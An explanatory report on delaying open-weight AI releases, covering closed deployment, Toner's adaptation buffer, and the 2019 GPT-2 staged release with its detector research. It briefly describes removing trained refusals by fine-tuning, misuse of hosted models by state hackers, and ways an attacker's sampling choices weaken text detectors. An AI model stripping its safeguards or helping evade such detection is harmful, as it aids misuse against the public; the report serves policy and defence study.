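# Delaying open-weight release until after a period of closed deployment

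## What delayed weight release is, and what the delay is meant to do

Delayed weight release means publishing an AI model in two steps. The developer first offers the model through a service on its own computers, then weeks, months or years later publishes the weights, the file of numbers that lets anyone run the model themselves. OpenAI tried an early form of this in 2019, when it published its language model GPT-2 in steps. The idea matters more now that models have become good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai let only selected security partners use its new model GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai delayed the weights because of the cybersecurity risk.

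A language model turns text into numbers and combines them with billions of other numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for each piece of text that might come next. Training sets the weights, which hold what the model has learned. Training is very expensive, but copying the finished file of weights costs almost nothing.

A model has open weights when its developer has published the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most developers keep back the training data and much of the code. Without these, outsiders can change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

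Delaying the release of a model's weights postpones the benefits of publishing them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists research that needs direct access to a model's internals, on-site use where sensitive data must not leave the premises, adaptation to neglected languages, and competition with a handful of large firms. Defenders also benefit because they can run and adapt a model on their own machines without depending on a provider.

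### What changes when the weights are public

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack. The refusals are part of the weights, so anyone who holds the weights can remove them with a modest amount of further training, known as fine-tuning. Only one person needs to do this, because others can download the modified model. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, counts thousands of "uncensored" versions on Hugging Face, the main public library of models. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards by accident while fine-tuning for something harmless.

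The developer can also no longer see who runs a copy of the model or for what purpose, and it cannot trace an attack back to a user. A licence may forbid some uses, but it is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. An improved version protects only the people who choose to install it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the risks cross borders as freely as the weights do, which makes misuse of open-weight models a shared international problem.

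The basic argument for waiting is that a developer can always publish the weights later but can't undo a release that came too early. That alone would justify waiting forever, so the case for a delay also needs some account of what the delay achieves.

With hosted access, the user sends a request to the maker's servers and gets an answer back, while the weights stay on those servers. The maker can log requests, limit their number, ban an account, or repair a safeguard for every user at once. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described how it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using its models. It argued that if the weights had been public, the same hackers could have run the model on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more such operations, which the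 company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and reports that the company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

These cases show that a developer can catch attackers, but also that attackers get in. They give no information about attackers who went undetected.

### From closed to open

Several forms of release lie between a model that no outsider can touch and one that anyone can download. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels:

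1. fully closed;
2. gradual or staged release;
3. hosted access, through a website or chat window;
4. access through an API, an interface by which other programs send requests to the model;
5. downloadable weights;
6. fully open, with training data and code included.

Models released closer to the open end are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but harder to control. Staged release differs from the other levels on this list because it involves moving through them over time. Delayed weight release is one form of staged release, in which a model goes from hosted access (by app or API) to downloadable weights.

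At most of these levels, the maker also decides who gets access. Solaiman treats this as a separate choice and warns that it works poorly for downloads, since approved researchers can pass the file to colleagues. With hosted access, the maker can withdraw permission later. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy statement from Thinking Machines, an American AI company that publishes its models, treats hosted fine-tuning as a separate stage, where Solaiman's list includes it under API access. Users retrain a model that stays on the provider's servers, which gives them much of the flexibility of open weights. This allows more misuse than question-and-answer access does, but the provider can still monitor users and cut them off.

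What a closed period can achieve depends heavily on who gets access. If the maker sells access to the public, attackers can buy it on the same day as everyone else. They get a version with safeguards and risk a ban, but defenders get no head start. If the maker admits only vetted defenders, such as software companies and security teams, defenders get to use the model first, and attackers must find another way to get access.

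Limiting early access to selected organisations also has drawbacks. In *Beyond Glasswing*, an essay on Anthropic's programme of this kind, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) note that the restriction holds back the model's benefits, makes the developer's claims hard to check, and divides organisations into those that have the technology and those that do not.

### Three uses of a closed period

One purpose of the delay is to learn what the model does in use, because laboratory tests cover only the uses that the testers thought of. Thinking Machines would therefore give the public monitored access before publishing weights, to see which kinds of misuse appear while it can still intervene. But users cannot strip out the safeguards during this period, so the logs do not show the behaviour that matters most after publication. OpenAI concluded in its 2024 comment that developers should themselves test the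 modifications a malicious user could make, including fine-tuning.

Another purpose of the delay is to give other people time to build defences. OpenAI suggested giving operators of critical infrastructure early access so they could use the model to improve their security. Against biological threats, it pointed to measures that may not involve AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Both OpenAI and Thinking Machines compare this with responsible disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the vendor privately and keeps it secret until a patch is ready. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the task look easier than it is. Responsible disclosure involves a known flaw that the vendor can patch, whereas a model that can find flaws in almost any program creates work for many vendors, with no clear end point.

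The closed period may also postpone misuse, which is useful even if nobody builds defences in the meantime. How useful it is depends on whom it delays. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, distinguishes opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is freely available, from sophisticated ones such as state agencies and organised criminal groups. Sophisticated attackers may steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries, use a model released abroad, or train their own model on the hosted model's answers (distillation). Poorly funded defenders often have none of these options, so a delay can hold back a hospital's security team for longer than it holds back a foreign intelligence service. Commey does not conclude that developers should release weights immediately, because opportunistic attackers may be numerous and the harm may be lasting.

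These aims conflict. A developer learns most when a large and varied public uses the model, but that public includes attackers. Admitting only a few dozen trusted companies does more to postpone misuse, but the developer then learns little about ordinary use, and most defenders are left without access.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, makes the best-known case for treating delay as a limited period for building defences. She accepts most of what advocates of strict control believe, including that AI may soon make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon, that some people will try, that society is not ready, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she rejects their remedy of keeping dangerous models from spreading at all. She mainly criticises a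 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose to track advanced chips, lock down model weights and build technical safeguards into models.

Her objection starts from how costs change over time. Training the best model of the day gets more expensive, while matching a level of performance that someone has already reached gets cheaper quickly. In its comment, OpenAI attributes the falling cost mainly to algorithms improving and spreading, and to more people getting access to computing power. Toner estimates that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

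Policy can therefore target either the frontier or a fixed capability. The frontier is whatever systems are most advanced at a given moment, and regulators can track them because they require enormous, visible resources. A fixed capability is a particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. Misuse is a fixed-capability problem because the novice needs only a model that is good enough, not the best in the world. Each year more people can afford to make such a model.

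Toner expects any attempt to restrict a fixed AI capability indefinitely to become more invasive and less effective over time. She compares it to an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

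Toner criticises many supporters of open release for stopping at that point, since the danger remains whether or not restriction works. She proposes using the time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it becomes widely available, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for it. For cyberattacks, she suggests training infrastructure operators, building the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biological threats, she mentions broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She offers these as sketches, since she is an expert in neither field. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged adaptation as a complement to controls on what models can do, but Toner puts adaptation first and treats delay as a way to support it.

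Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping frontier models private for a while, and Toner favours that kind of friction. Researchers can start it earlier by forecasting a capability before it arrives, for instance with trials that measure how much a model helps novices with biological tasks. Toner also suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position.

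Toner does not claim that the buffer will be long enough. Very fast progress could bring several threats at once, a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, or defences could prove too hard to build in time. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, and is less confident that adaptation can deal with AI systems that escape human control.

There is a further limit for any single developer. Holding back one model lengthens the buffer only until somebody else publishes an equivalent.

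### Four conditions for a useful delay

Commey states that for a defender-first window to work, the selected defenders must have their protection running before adversaries obtain a substitute and before the public release. His model leaves out several ways this can fail, including leaks from the selected recipients and fixes that do not work. Together with what other authors report about defenders, this gives four conditions that a delay must meet to protect anyone.

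The weights have to stay secret during the closed period, because a theft or leak would end it early, possibly before defenders have begun preparing.

The delay can keep a dangerous capability from attackers only if no substitute appears in the meantime. Attackers can use a rival's open model if it is good enough for the attack in question, even if it is worse overall. The developer can't control what others publish, even if it keeps its own weights secure.

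Defenders must be able to use the delay to protect themselves. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a quarantine, which helps only if someone develops and distributes a vaccine before it ends. Hospitals, water utilities and ports rarely have staff who can build defenses from a raw model. They need tools that work with their systems, as well as people to install them, and someone has to decide who gets help first.

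Finally, the defences must be in place before the weights are public. Finding a flaw and writing a patch don't protect a system until the patch is installed. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that organisations have for years taken weeks to months to install patches after their release, while attackers with AI may exploit a new flaw within minutes or hours. Aspen Digital reviewed the months since Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and concluded that new models have sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. This evidence suggests that this condition is the hardest to meet and the one a developer can do the least about alone.

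A delay can meet these four conditions for some attackers and not for others. For example, if only a state can obtain a substitute for the withheld model, the delay is still useful against amateurs. This report applies the four conditions to each of the cases that follow, from GPT-2 to Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Claude Mythos Preview.

### When the clock starts

The length of a delay depends on when the count starts. It can start on the day outsiders first use the model, usually its API launch, or on the day the capability first appears in any developer's model.

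The amount of warning defenders get can differ greatly depending on whether it is counted from the model's own release or from the first appearance of the capability. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on June 16, 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged its cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February. Defenders therefore had at least four months' warning counting from the first appearance of the capability, but none counting from GLM-5.2's own release. The amount of warning also depends on which capability is measured. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's overall capabilities to a model from December 2025, two months before Opus 4.6.

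Toner would start the buffer even sooner, at the first clear forecast. OpenAI had written that its Deep Research system was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took that statement as the start of the buffer and argued that work on countermeasures should begin then.

The time since the API launch is the delay the maker chose, and it shows how long the maker could watch its own model in use. To measure how long the world had to prepare, the count has to start when the capability first appeared in any model. A maker that trails the frontier can fairly argue that part of the wait is over before its own model exists, but only if defenders knew about the capability and acted on it. When a model is the first to reach a dangerous capability, the two counts start at almost the same time, and defenders have only the closed period to prepare unless someone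 forecast the capability earlier.

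## GPT-2 in 2019: a release in four steps over nine months

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (weights). OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening sentence for a page or more in fairly coherent prose, although getting a good result usually took a few tries. Labs at the time generally published their trained models along with their papers, as Google had done with BERT a few months before, so the refusal itself drew attention.

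OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives the reason as concern that people would use the model to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI was worried about fake news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI published a technical paper, the code for generating text and the smallest of its four versions of the model. It kept back the training data, the training code and the larger versions.

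OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected other researchers to reproduce the model, but hoped that few could do so at first, which would give the field some time to discuss the consequences. It promised to return to the subject in six months but set no date for publishing the full model. The plan to publish successively larger versions came in May. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes this change as a revision of OpenAI's stance.

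### The four releases

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's reasons for publishing this version |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | It was much less risky than the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Six months of watching had turned up useful applications and no malicious ones |
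| November 5 | 1.5 billion | Readers found its text barely more credible than the previous version's, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and the weights would help people build detectors |

The last release came 264 days after the announcement. (OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, but the models are the same.)

OpenAI expected larger versions to be more open to misuse because they wrote more coherent text. According to the August report, quoted by the technology news site VentureBeat, it wanted to use what it learned from each version to decide about the next. In May it weighed how easily people could generate coherent text with each size, how much human effort that took, how soon others would publish an equivalent, and how much demand there was for harmless uses. This approach works if the danger grows gradually with size, but watching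 the smaller models would have given no warning of any ability that only the largest model had.

In February OpenAI had withheld the full model because it might be dangerous. By August it planned to publish the model within a few months, unless a partner's research or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version gave it a reason not to.

In November OpenAI reported that it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had meanwhile shown that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions. OpenAI had no sign that an extremist group had done this, but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. This limitation is important because OpenAI could not observe what people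 did with the copies they downloaded.

### How this differs from hosting a model first

Unlike the developers in current proposals, OpenAI had no hosted service in 2019 on which to offer the full model first. It launched its first commercial product, an API, in June 2020, according to a Bloomberg story in Slashdot's *Trillions of Words Analyzed, OpenAI Sets Loose AI Language Colossus*. The public instead got the weights of smaller versions of the model. OpenAI kept no log of how people used them, could not ban anyone from using them, and could not withdraw any of the four releases.

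Adam King, a machine-learning engineer who had no part in the release, ran a website where people could try GPT-2 without downloading it. He put the full model online within an hour of its publication, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*.

Releasing smaller versions of GPT-2 first had one advantage over hosting the full model. Outsiders could fine-tune them, build products on them and try to abuse them in the same ways they later could with the full one. Much of this activity doesn't appear in a hosted service's logs, but OpenAI learned about it only when people published their results.

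### What OpenAI did between releases

From May OpenAI shared the two largest versions with outside partners, and by August it had named four research institutions as partners. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism looked at uses by extremists, the University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether detectors still work after someone has fine-tuned the model. OpenAI also published its legal agreement for sharing models for other labs to reuse. For researchers without access, it released about 250,000 samples of text for each model and sampling method. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account of the process, presents the partnerships as a companion to staged release, with joint research taking place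 in the time between releases set aside for studying risks and benefits.

OpenAI chose the partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) treats this as a weakness, because auditors may fear losing early access if they share unflattering results. It proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. The choice of partners also limited how much the delay could help defenders, because none of the four ran a social network or an email service, where the fake posts and spam would have appeared.

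Without logs, OpenAI had to monitor misuse by looking for evidence of people using the models, working with security experts, and relying on "expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses". MIT Technology Review's account of the August findings mentions code completion tools, grammar help, and question-answering systems for medical assistance. These examples are decent evidence that people had found good uses for the smaller models, but weaker evidence about bad uses, since spammers don't usually disclose their methods.

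OpenAI also talked to other labs, since any of them could have ended the delay early by releasing a similar model. It discussed publication norms with the Partnership on AI, an industry and research body, and the two then started a joint project on them. Several other groups held back their own models. Hugging Face decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI kept the large versions of their model Grover private. The startup AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator.

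OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". The talks required people to speak candidly about unreleased, proprietary systems, and it was often unclear whom to contact at another organisation. Shevlane is less hopeful in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. He found some minor successes in changing how researchers share their work but slow progress overall, and he argues that the scientific field is an insecure basis for such rules. Researchers expect to publish their models and build careers on doing so, and nobody had the authority to make them wait.

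### The copies

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019), co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that a copy could be trained in a month on 80 rented graphics chips for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A group willing to wait ten months could buy eight chips and do it for around $20,000. He expected the first successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

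Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was the first to try to replicate GPT-2. He recounts in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he spent €600 to €800 of his own money and about 200 hours, mostly in April and May. Google gave him the computing power for free through a programme for researchers. In June he announced that he would publish his 1.5-billion-parameter model on July 1 unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

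His copy turned out to be poor. With OpenAI's help, he measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, OpenAI's model scored 8.63 and his scored 109.47. Leahy wrote in *Addendum* that he doubted his copy was even as dangerous as OpenAI's smallest version, though he thought he knew how to fix its poor performance.

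Leahy decided not to publish his copy. His reasons, quoted at length in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, had little to do with its quality. An hour's conversation with three OpenAI employees didn't convince him, but he changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Leahy came to think that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then. One commenter called his decision purely symbolic because the copy was so weak. It still shows that persuasion could work on someone who had fully intended to publish.

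By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet published a full-size model. Later that month, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published one. Neither had worked on language models before. Their write-up, *OpenGPT-2*, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again donated. Their model's perplexity was similar to that of OpenAI's model on most of the datasets they tested.

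The students had adapted the code of Grover, whose makers were also holding back their largest models. Keeping the weights private was evidently not enough to prevent replication when the code was available and someone else would pay for the computers. The students also had to rebuild OpenAI's unpublished training data. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that their version was still getting close to 500,000 downloads a month.

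The full-size model had a public substitute about six months after the announcement, well before OpenAI published its own. Howard had predicted the price correctly, and the time fitted his estimate of at least a couple of months. The price then fell, much as one would expect from Toner's argument about fixed capabilities. Willison (2024) noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that by May 2024 a programmer could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in that time and for that price.

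NVIDIA had also trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters by August, and in November OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models than its own since the summer. OpenAI had kept to its schedule anyway, to give developers of future powerful models "a test case of a full staged release process". From September onwards, the wait did little to keep the capability from anyone and mostly served to test staged release.

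### The argument in 2019

Many researchers thought the affair was a publicity stunt. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among them, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, argued in an essay carried by Zeus News that GPT-2 was good but ordinary work that any of dozens of labs might have produced within a month or two. He could not see what withholding it would achieve. He suspected OpenAI of orchestrating the press coverage, though he granted that its staff might also be sincerely worried. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, which The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* calls a fairly normal way to announce a result.

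The digital-rights group EFF objected that some of those journalists had used the full model while academics could not. It also said that OpenAI had listed general risks without seriously assessing them, and that outsiders had no way to check. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, argued in a live discussion with OpenAI researchers, which VentureBeat reported, that the policy would hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and do little to stop malicious groups from making a copy. After publishing his own copy, Cohen told MIT Technology Review that large language models were the best tools for detecting text written by such models, so withholding them slowed down defenders more than imitators.

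The evidence of danger was weak in February, but stronger than some critics believed. Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, judged that none of OpenAI's samples were good enough for direct misuse. In the best-known sample, a story about unicorns, the animals have a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. Zhang later added a correction because he had linked to the wrong set of unselected samples, and the right ones were much closer in quality to those OpenAI had picked. Cornell's research then found that readers believed GPT-2's articles nearly as often as real ones, although a person had chosen which articles to show them.

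Even people who accepted the danger disagreed about whether a delay could reduce it. Zhang thought public awareness was the best protection against fake text, as it had been against doctored photographs, but he would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date. EFF rejected OpenAI's comparison with responsible disclosure because no vendor could fix the problem, so no finite wait would make publication safer. Howard saw a real benefit in the "breathing room" but worried that a foreign government could easily afford a copy while most of the people it targeted could not. He said he did not know whether OpenAI should publish.

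OpenAI's defenders mostly conceded that others would soon copy the model. Zelikman (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, expected a copy within a few months. He supported the decision because he wanted the field to work out its rules on a case where mistakes would do little harm. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, gave much the same reason in August, telling MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was producing one because none existed.

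The copies do not refute this argument, because a rehearsal is useful whether or not the model is dangerous. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good for a model so easy to replicate but might set a useful precedent. But OpenAI had justified the rehearsal to the public as protection against a real threat, and critics who saw no such threat had reason to doubt the next warning. In 2024, after he had moved to Anthropic, Clark compared the decision to a trader's problem, in which a person can be right about what is coming and still have little chance of getting the timing right (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

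## What detection research achieved during the GPT-2 release

OpenAI held GPT-2 back partly in the hope of buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society adapt, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. Preparing for fake text mostly meant finding ways to recognise it. A social network or email provider that could recognise machine-written text could remove it, label it, or look more closely at the accounts behind it.

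### Reading the word probabilities

A program generates text by picking each word according to probabilities calculated by a language model. If it picks at random in proportion to those probabilities, it occasionally picks a very unlikely word, and the text becomes less coherent. Most programs therefore limit the choice. Top-k sampling picks only from the k most likely words, often 40. Nucleus sampling picks from the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to a set share, such as 96%. Both methods make the text read better, but they leave a statistical trace because people use unlikely words more often than these programs do.

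*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presented a free online tool that makes this trace visible. The tool runs a text through a language model and calculates each word's probability, its rank among all the words that could have come next, and how uncertain the model was at that point (the entropy of its prediction). It colours words in the model's top 10 green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red, and anything rarer purple. A machine-written passage comes out mostly green and yellow, with less red and purple than human writing.

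To test the idea, Gehrmann and colleagues compared 150 passages by people with 100 articles by the full GPT-2 and 50 by Heliograf, the Washington Post's automatic writer of sports and election reports. Words outside the model's top 100 predictions appeared about 2.4 times as often in the human passages as in the machine ones. A simple classifier that used only the ranks of words in the model's predictions had an AUC of 0.87, meaning it would rate a random machine text as more suspicious than a random human text 87% of the time. A classifier that used only word counts scored 0.63.

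The tool used the smallest GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the full version. When Gehrmann and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with BERT, Google's public model, the score fell only to 0.85. A detector evidently didn't need the weights of the model that generated the text, as long as that model selected words in a similar way.

Gehrmann and colleagues also tested whether the colours help people. Thirty-five students judged five texts without the colours and got 54% right, barely better than guessing. After a short tutorial, they judged five more with the colours and got 72% right. Everyone saw the coloured texts second, so practice may explain some of the gain. An attacker could force the program to pick rarer words, but this would make the text less coherent and less likely to fool a reader.

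### Training a classifier

Researchers can also let a program find the differences itself. They take an existing language model, add a final layer that outputs "human" or "machine", and adjust the weights on thousands of labelled examples until the model makes few mistakes.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, used one model, Grover, both to generate fake news and to detect it. Grover writes a news article to fit a given headline, author, date and website. The detector was a version of Grover saved earlier in its training, then trained further on 5,000 machine-written and 5,000 human-written articles. It classified 92% of new articles correctly, compared with 73% for the best existing classifier. Much of that lead came from the detector's size of 1.5 billion parameters. A smaller Grover detector, the same size as its largest competitors, reached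 only about 80%.

Zellers and colleagues explain the traces with a short calculation. If a program uses nucleus sampling with a share of p, every word it writes falls inside the top p of the model's probabilities. A person isn't bound by that limit, so the chance that a human text of n words stays inside it throughout is about pⁿ. For p = 0.96, that is less than 2% for a 100-word passage and practically zero for a full article. The forger can drop the limit, but then the text drifts further from human writing as it gets longer, because the model learned only from human text and never from its own mistakes. Detection was hardest with p between roughly 0.94 and 0.98, where neither trace was very strong.

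In the same study, detection accuracy was around 90% when the detector and the generator were the same size. It rose above 98% when the detector was larger and fell below 81% when the generator was larger. During a staged release, defenders with only the published small models would therefore have been at a disadvantage against anyone who had trained a full-size copy.

The other result concerns a platform that has collected only a few fake articles from a new attacker. A detector trained only on 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover did no better than chance. When Zellers and colleagues added articles from a smaller Grover to the training set, accuracy rose to about 78%. This is decent evidence that publishing smaller versions first can help defenders prepare for a larger one, at least when the models belong to the same family.

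### OpenAI's dataset and its two detectors

In May 2019, OpenAI released two million GPT-2 samples to outside researchers, a quarter of them from the full model. Outsiders could therefore study the full model's writing six months before they could run it. OpenAI generated half of the two million texts by random sampling and half by top-40 sampling, and published 250,000 human-written web documents for comparison. It added samples from a full-size model that it had fine-tuned to write Amazon reviews, because it expected attackers to fine-tune too.

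With the dataset came a simple detector, which compares how often single words and pairs of words occur. Clark, Radford and Wu, who worked on it at OpenAI, reported how often it classified texts correctly:

| GPT-2 version (parameters) | Random sampling | Top-40 sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| 355 million | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 774 million | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 74.3% | 92.7% |

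Larger models were mostly harder to detect, but the sampling method mattered more for the largest ones. Top-40 sampling produces too many pronouns and too few proper names, which even a word count can detect. An attacker who knew this could switch to random sampling and accept somewhat worse prose.

Clark and colleagues found two further weaknesses. Accuracy dropped by about 15% on texts of 500 characters, the length of a long paragraph. The detection rate for top-40 samples fell from 92.7% to 70.2% on the fine-tuned model's Amazon reviews, and about half of that fall was due to the reviews being short. These weaknesses matter because much of the misuse that OpenAI had warned about in February, such as spam and fake social media posts, consists of short texts in a particular style.

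OpenAI published a stronger detector on November 5, together with the full model. It had fine-tuned RoBERTa, an existing language model that fills in missing words, to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from human web text. OpenAI reported a detection rate of about 95%, though this still depended heavily on the method used to sample GPT-2's text. The detector was more reliable when its training texts came from a range of sampling methods, and more accurate when it was trained on the output of larger models. According to the description in Microsoft's *roberta base openai detector*, half the test texts were human and half were GPT-2's, and each was 510 tokens long, or a few hundred words. The 95% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for shorter texts such as tweets or product reviews.

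The RoBERTa detector also weakened Zellers and colleagues' conclusion from Grover that a generator is the best detector of its own text. *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022) notes that findings with RoBERTa, which doesn't generate text, contradict this. OpenAI had far more samples to train on than the 5,000 that Zellers and colleagues allowed their detectors, which may explain some of the difference.

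### Why 95% was not enough

A detection rate of 95% sounds high, but how useful it is depends on how common machine-written text is. Suppose a detector catches 95% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and a platform runs it on 10,000 texts of which 1%, or 100, come from a machine. It catches 95 of those. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 human texts, which is 495. Of the 590 texts it flags, only 95 are machine-written:

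95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

The platform would be wrong about five of every six texts it flagged. In a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts, the same detector would be correct for 95% of the texts it flagged, so a laboratory score is a poor guide to a detector's performance on a platform.

In August OpenAI had estimated that a deployed system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while its own research had reached the low to mid 90s. If 1% of texts are machine-written, and a detector catches 99.9% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of human-written texts, about 91% of the texts it flags are machine-written. At 99.99% and 0.01%, about 99% are. Going from 95% to 99.9% accuracy means cutting the error rate by a factor of fifty.

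A weaker detector can still help a human moderator. In the example, filtering raises the share of machine-written texts from one in a hundred to about one in six, so a moderator searching for fakes has far less to read. In November, OpenAI judged 95% too low for a detector working alone and recommended that platforms combine detectors with human judgment, public education and metadata (information about a text other than its words).

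### Readers and propaganda

Readers might be able to recognise fake text even if machines can't do so reliably. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) tested this with GPT-2. OpenAI, where Brundage worked, gave the researchers early access to the model under a non-disclosure agreement.

In the first experiment in "All the News That's Fit to Fabricate", three sizes of GPT-2 each continued a New York Times story about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship from its opening one or two sentences. People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, then read either the original or one of the machine-written versions, with about 500 respondents for each model size. They found the stories by the 355-million-parameter model much less credible than the original. They found those by the two larger models about as credible as the original,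 and in one case more credible.

The appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* explains that the researchers discarded GPT-2 stories with obvious errors and kept the most convincing, so the stories they used were not typical of its output. One rejected story drifted from North Korea to Easter cake and chocolate chip pancakes. A propagandist with decent English and some spare time could select stories the same way, so the results are informative about that threat. They show less about spam or fake comments produced in bulk with nobody checking them.

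When OpenAI published the full model, it cited Cornell credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for the three sizes. Collecting these scores was a sensible use of the time between releases, but they measured only how believable the text was. A model can also become more useful to a spammer in other ways, for instance by needing fewer attempts to produce a usable text.

Readers can believe a story without changing their minds. In another experiment, Kreps and colleagues showed some readers immigration stories from Fox News, the Huffington Post and the Associated Press. Others saw GPT-2 versions, either with or without a notice that a machine had written them. None of the stories changed attitudes to immigration. A single article is a weak test of what a long campaign could do, but the finding counts against the more alarming predictions of 2019. But Kreps and McCain also observed,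 in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, that readers could spot factual and grammatical errors in a story and still take it for real.

The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism also tested whether detectors could recognise propaganda from its fine-tuned GPT-2 models. According to OpenAI's summary, the detectors had low accuracy on these texts but could still give an expert reasonable suspicion that someone was using a generator. Clark and colleagues likewise measured a drop in accuracy on Amazon reviews, and detectors performed worst on text from fine-tuned models.

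### What depended on the delay and what on the weights

OpenAI published the full model partly to help with detection. Zellers and colleagues had made the same case for releasing Grover, arguing that people would have little defence against attackers if generators stayed private. If they were right, then Vanya Cohen, one of the students who copied GPT-2, was also right to complain that withholding such models slowed down defenders.

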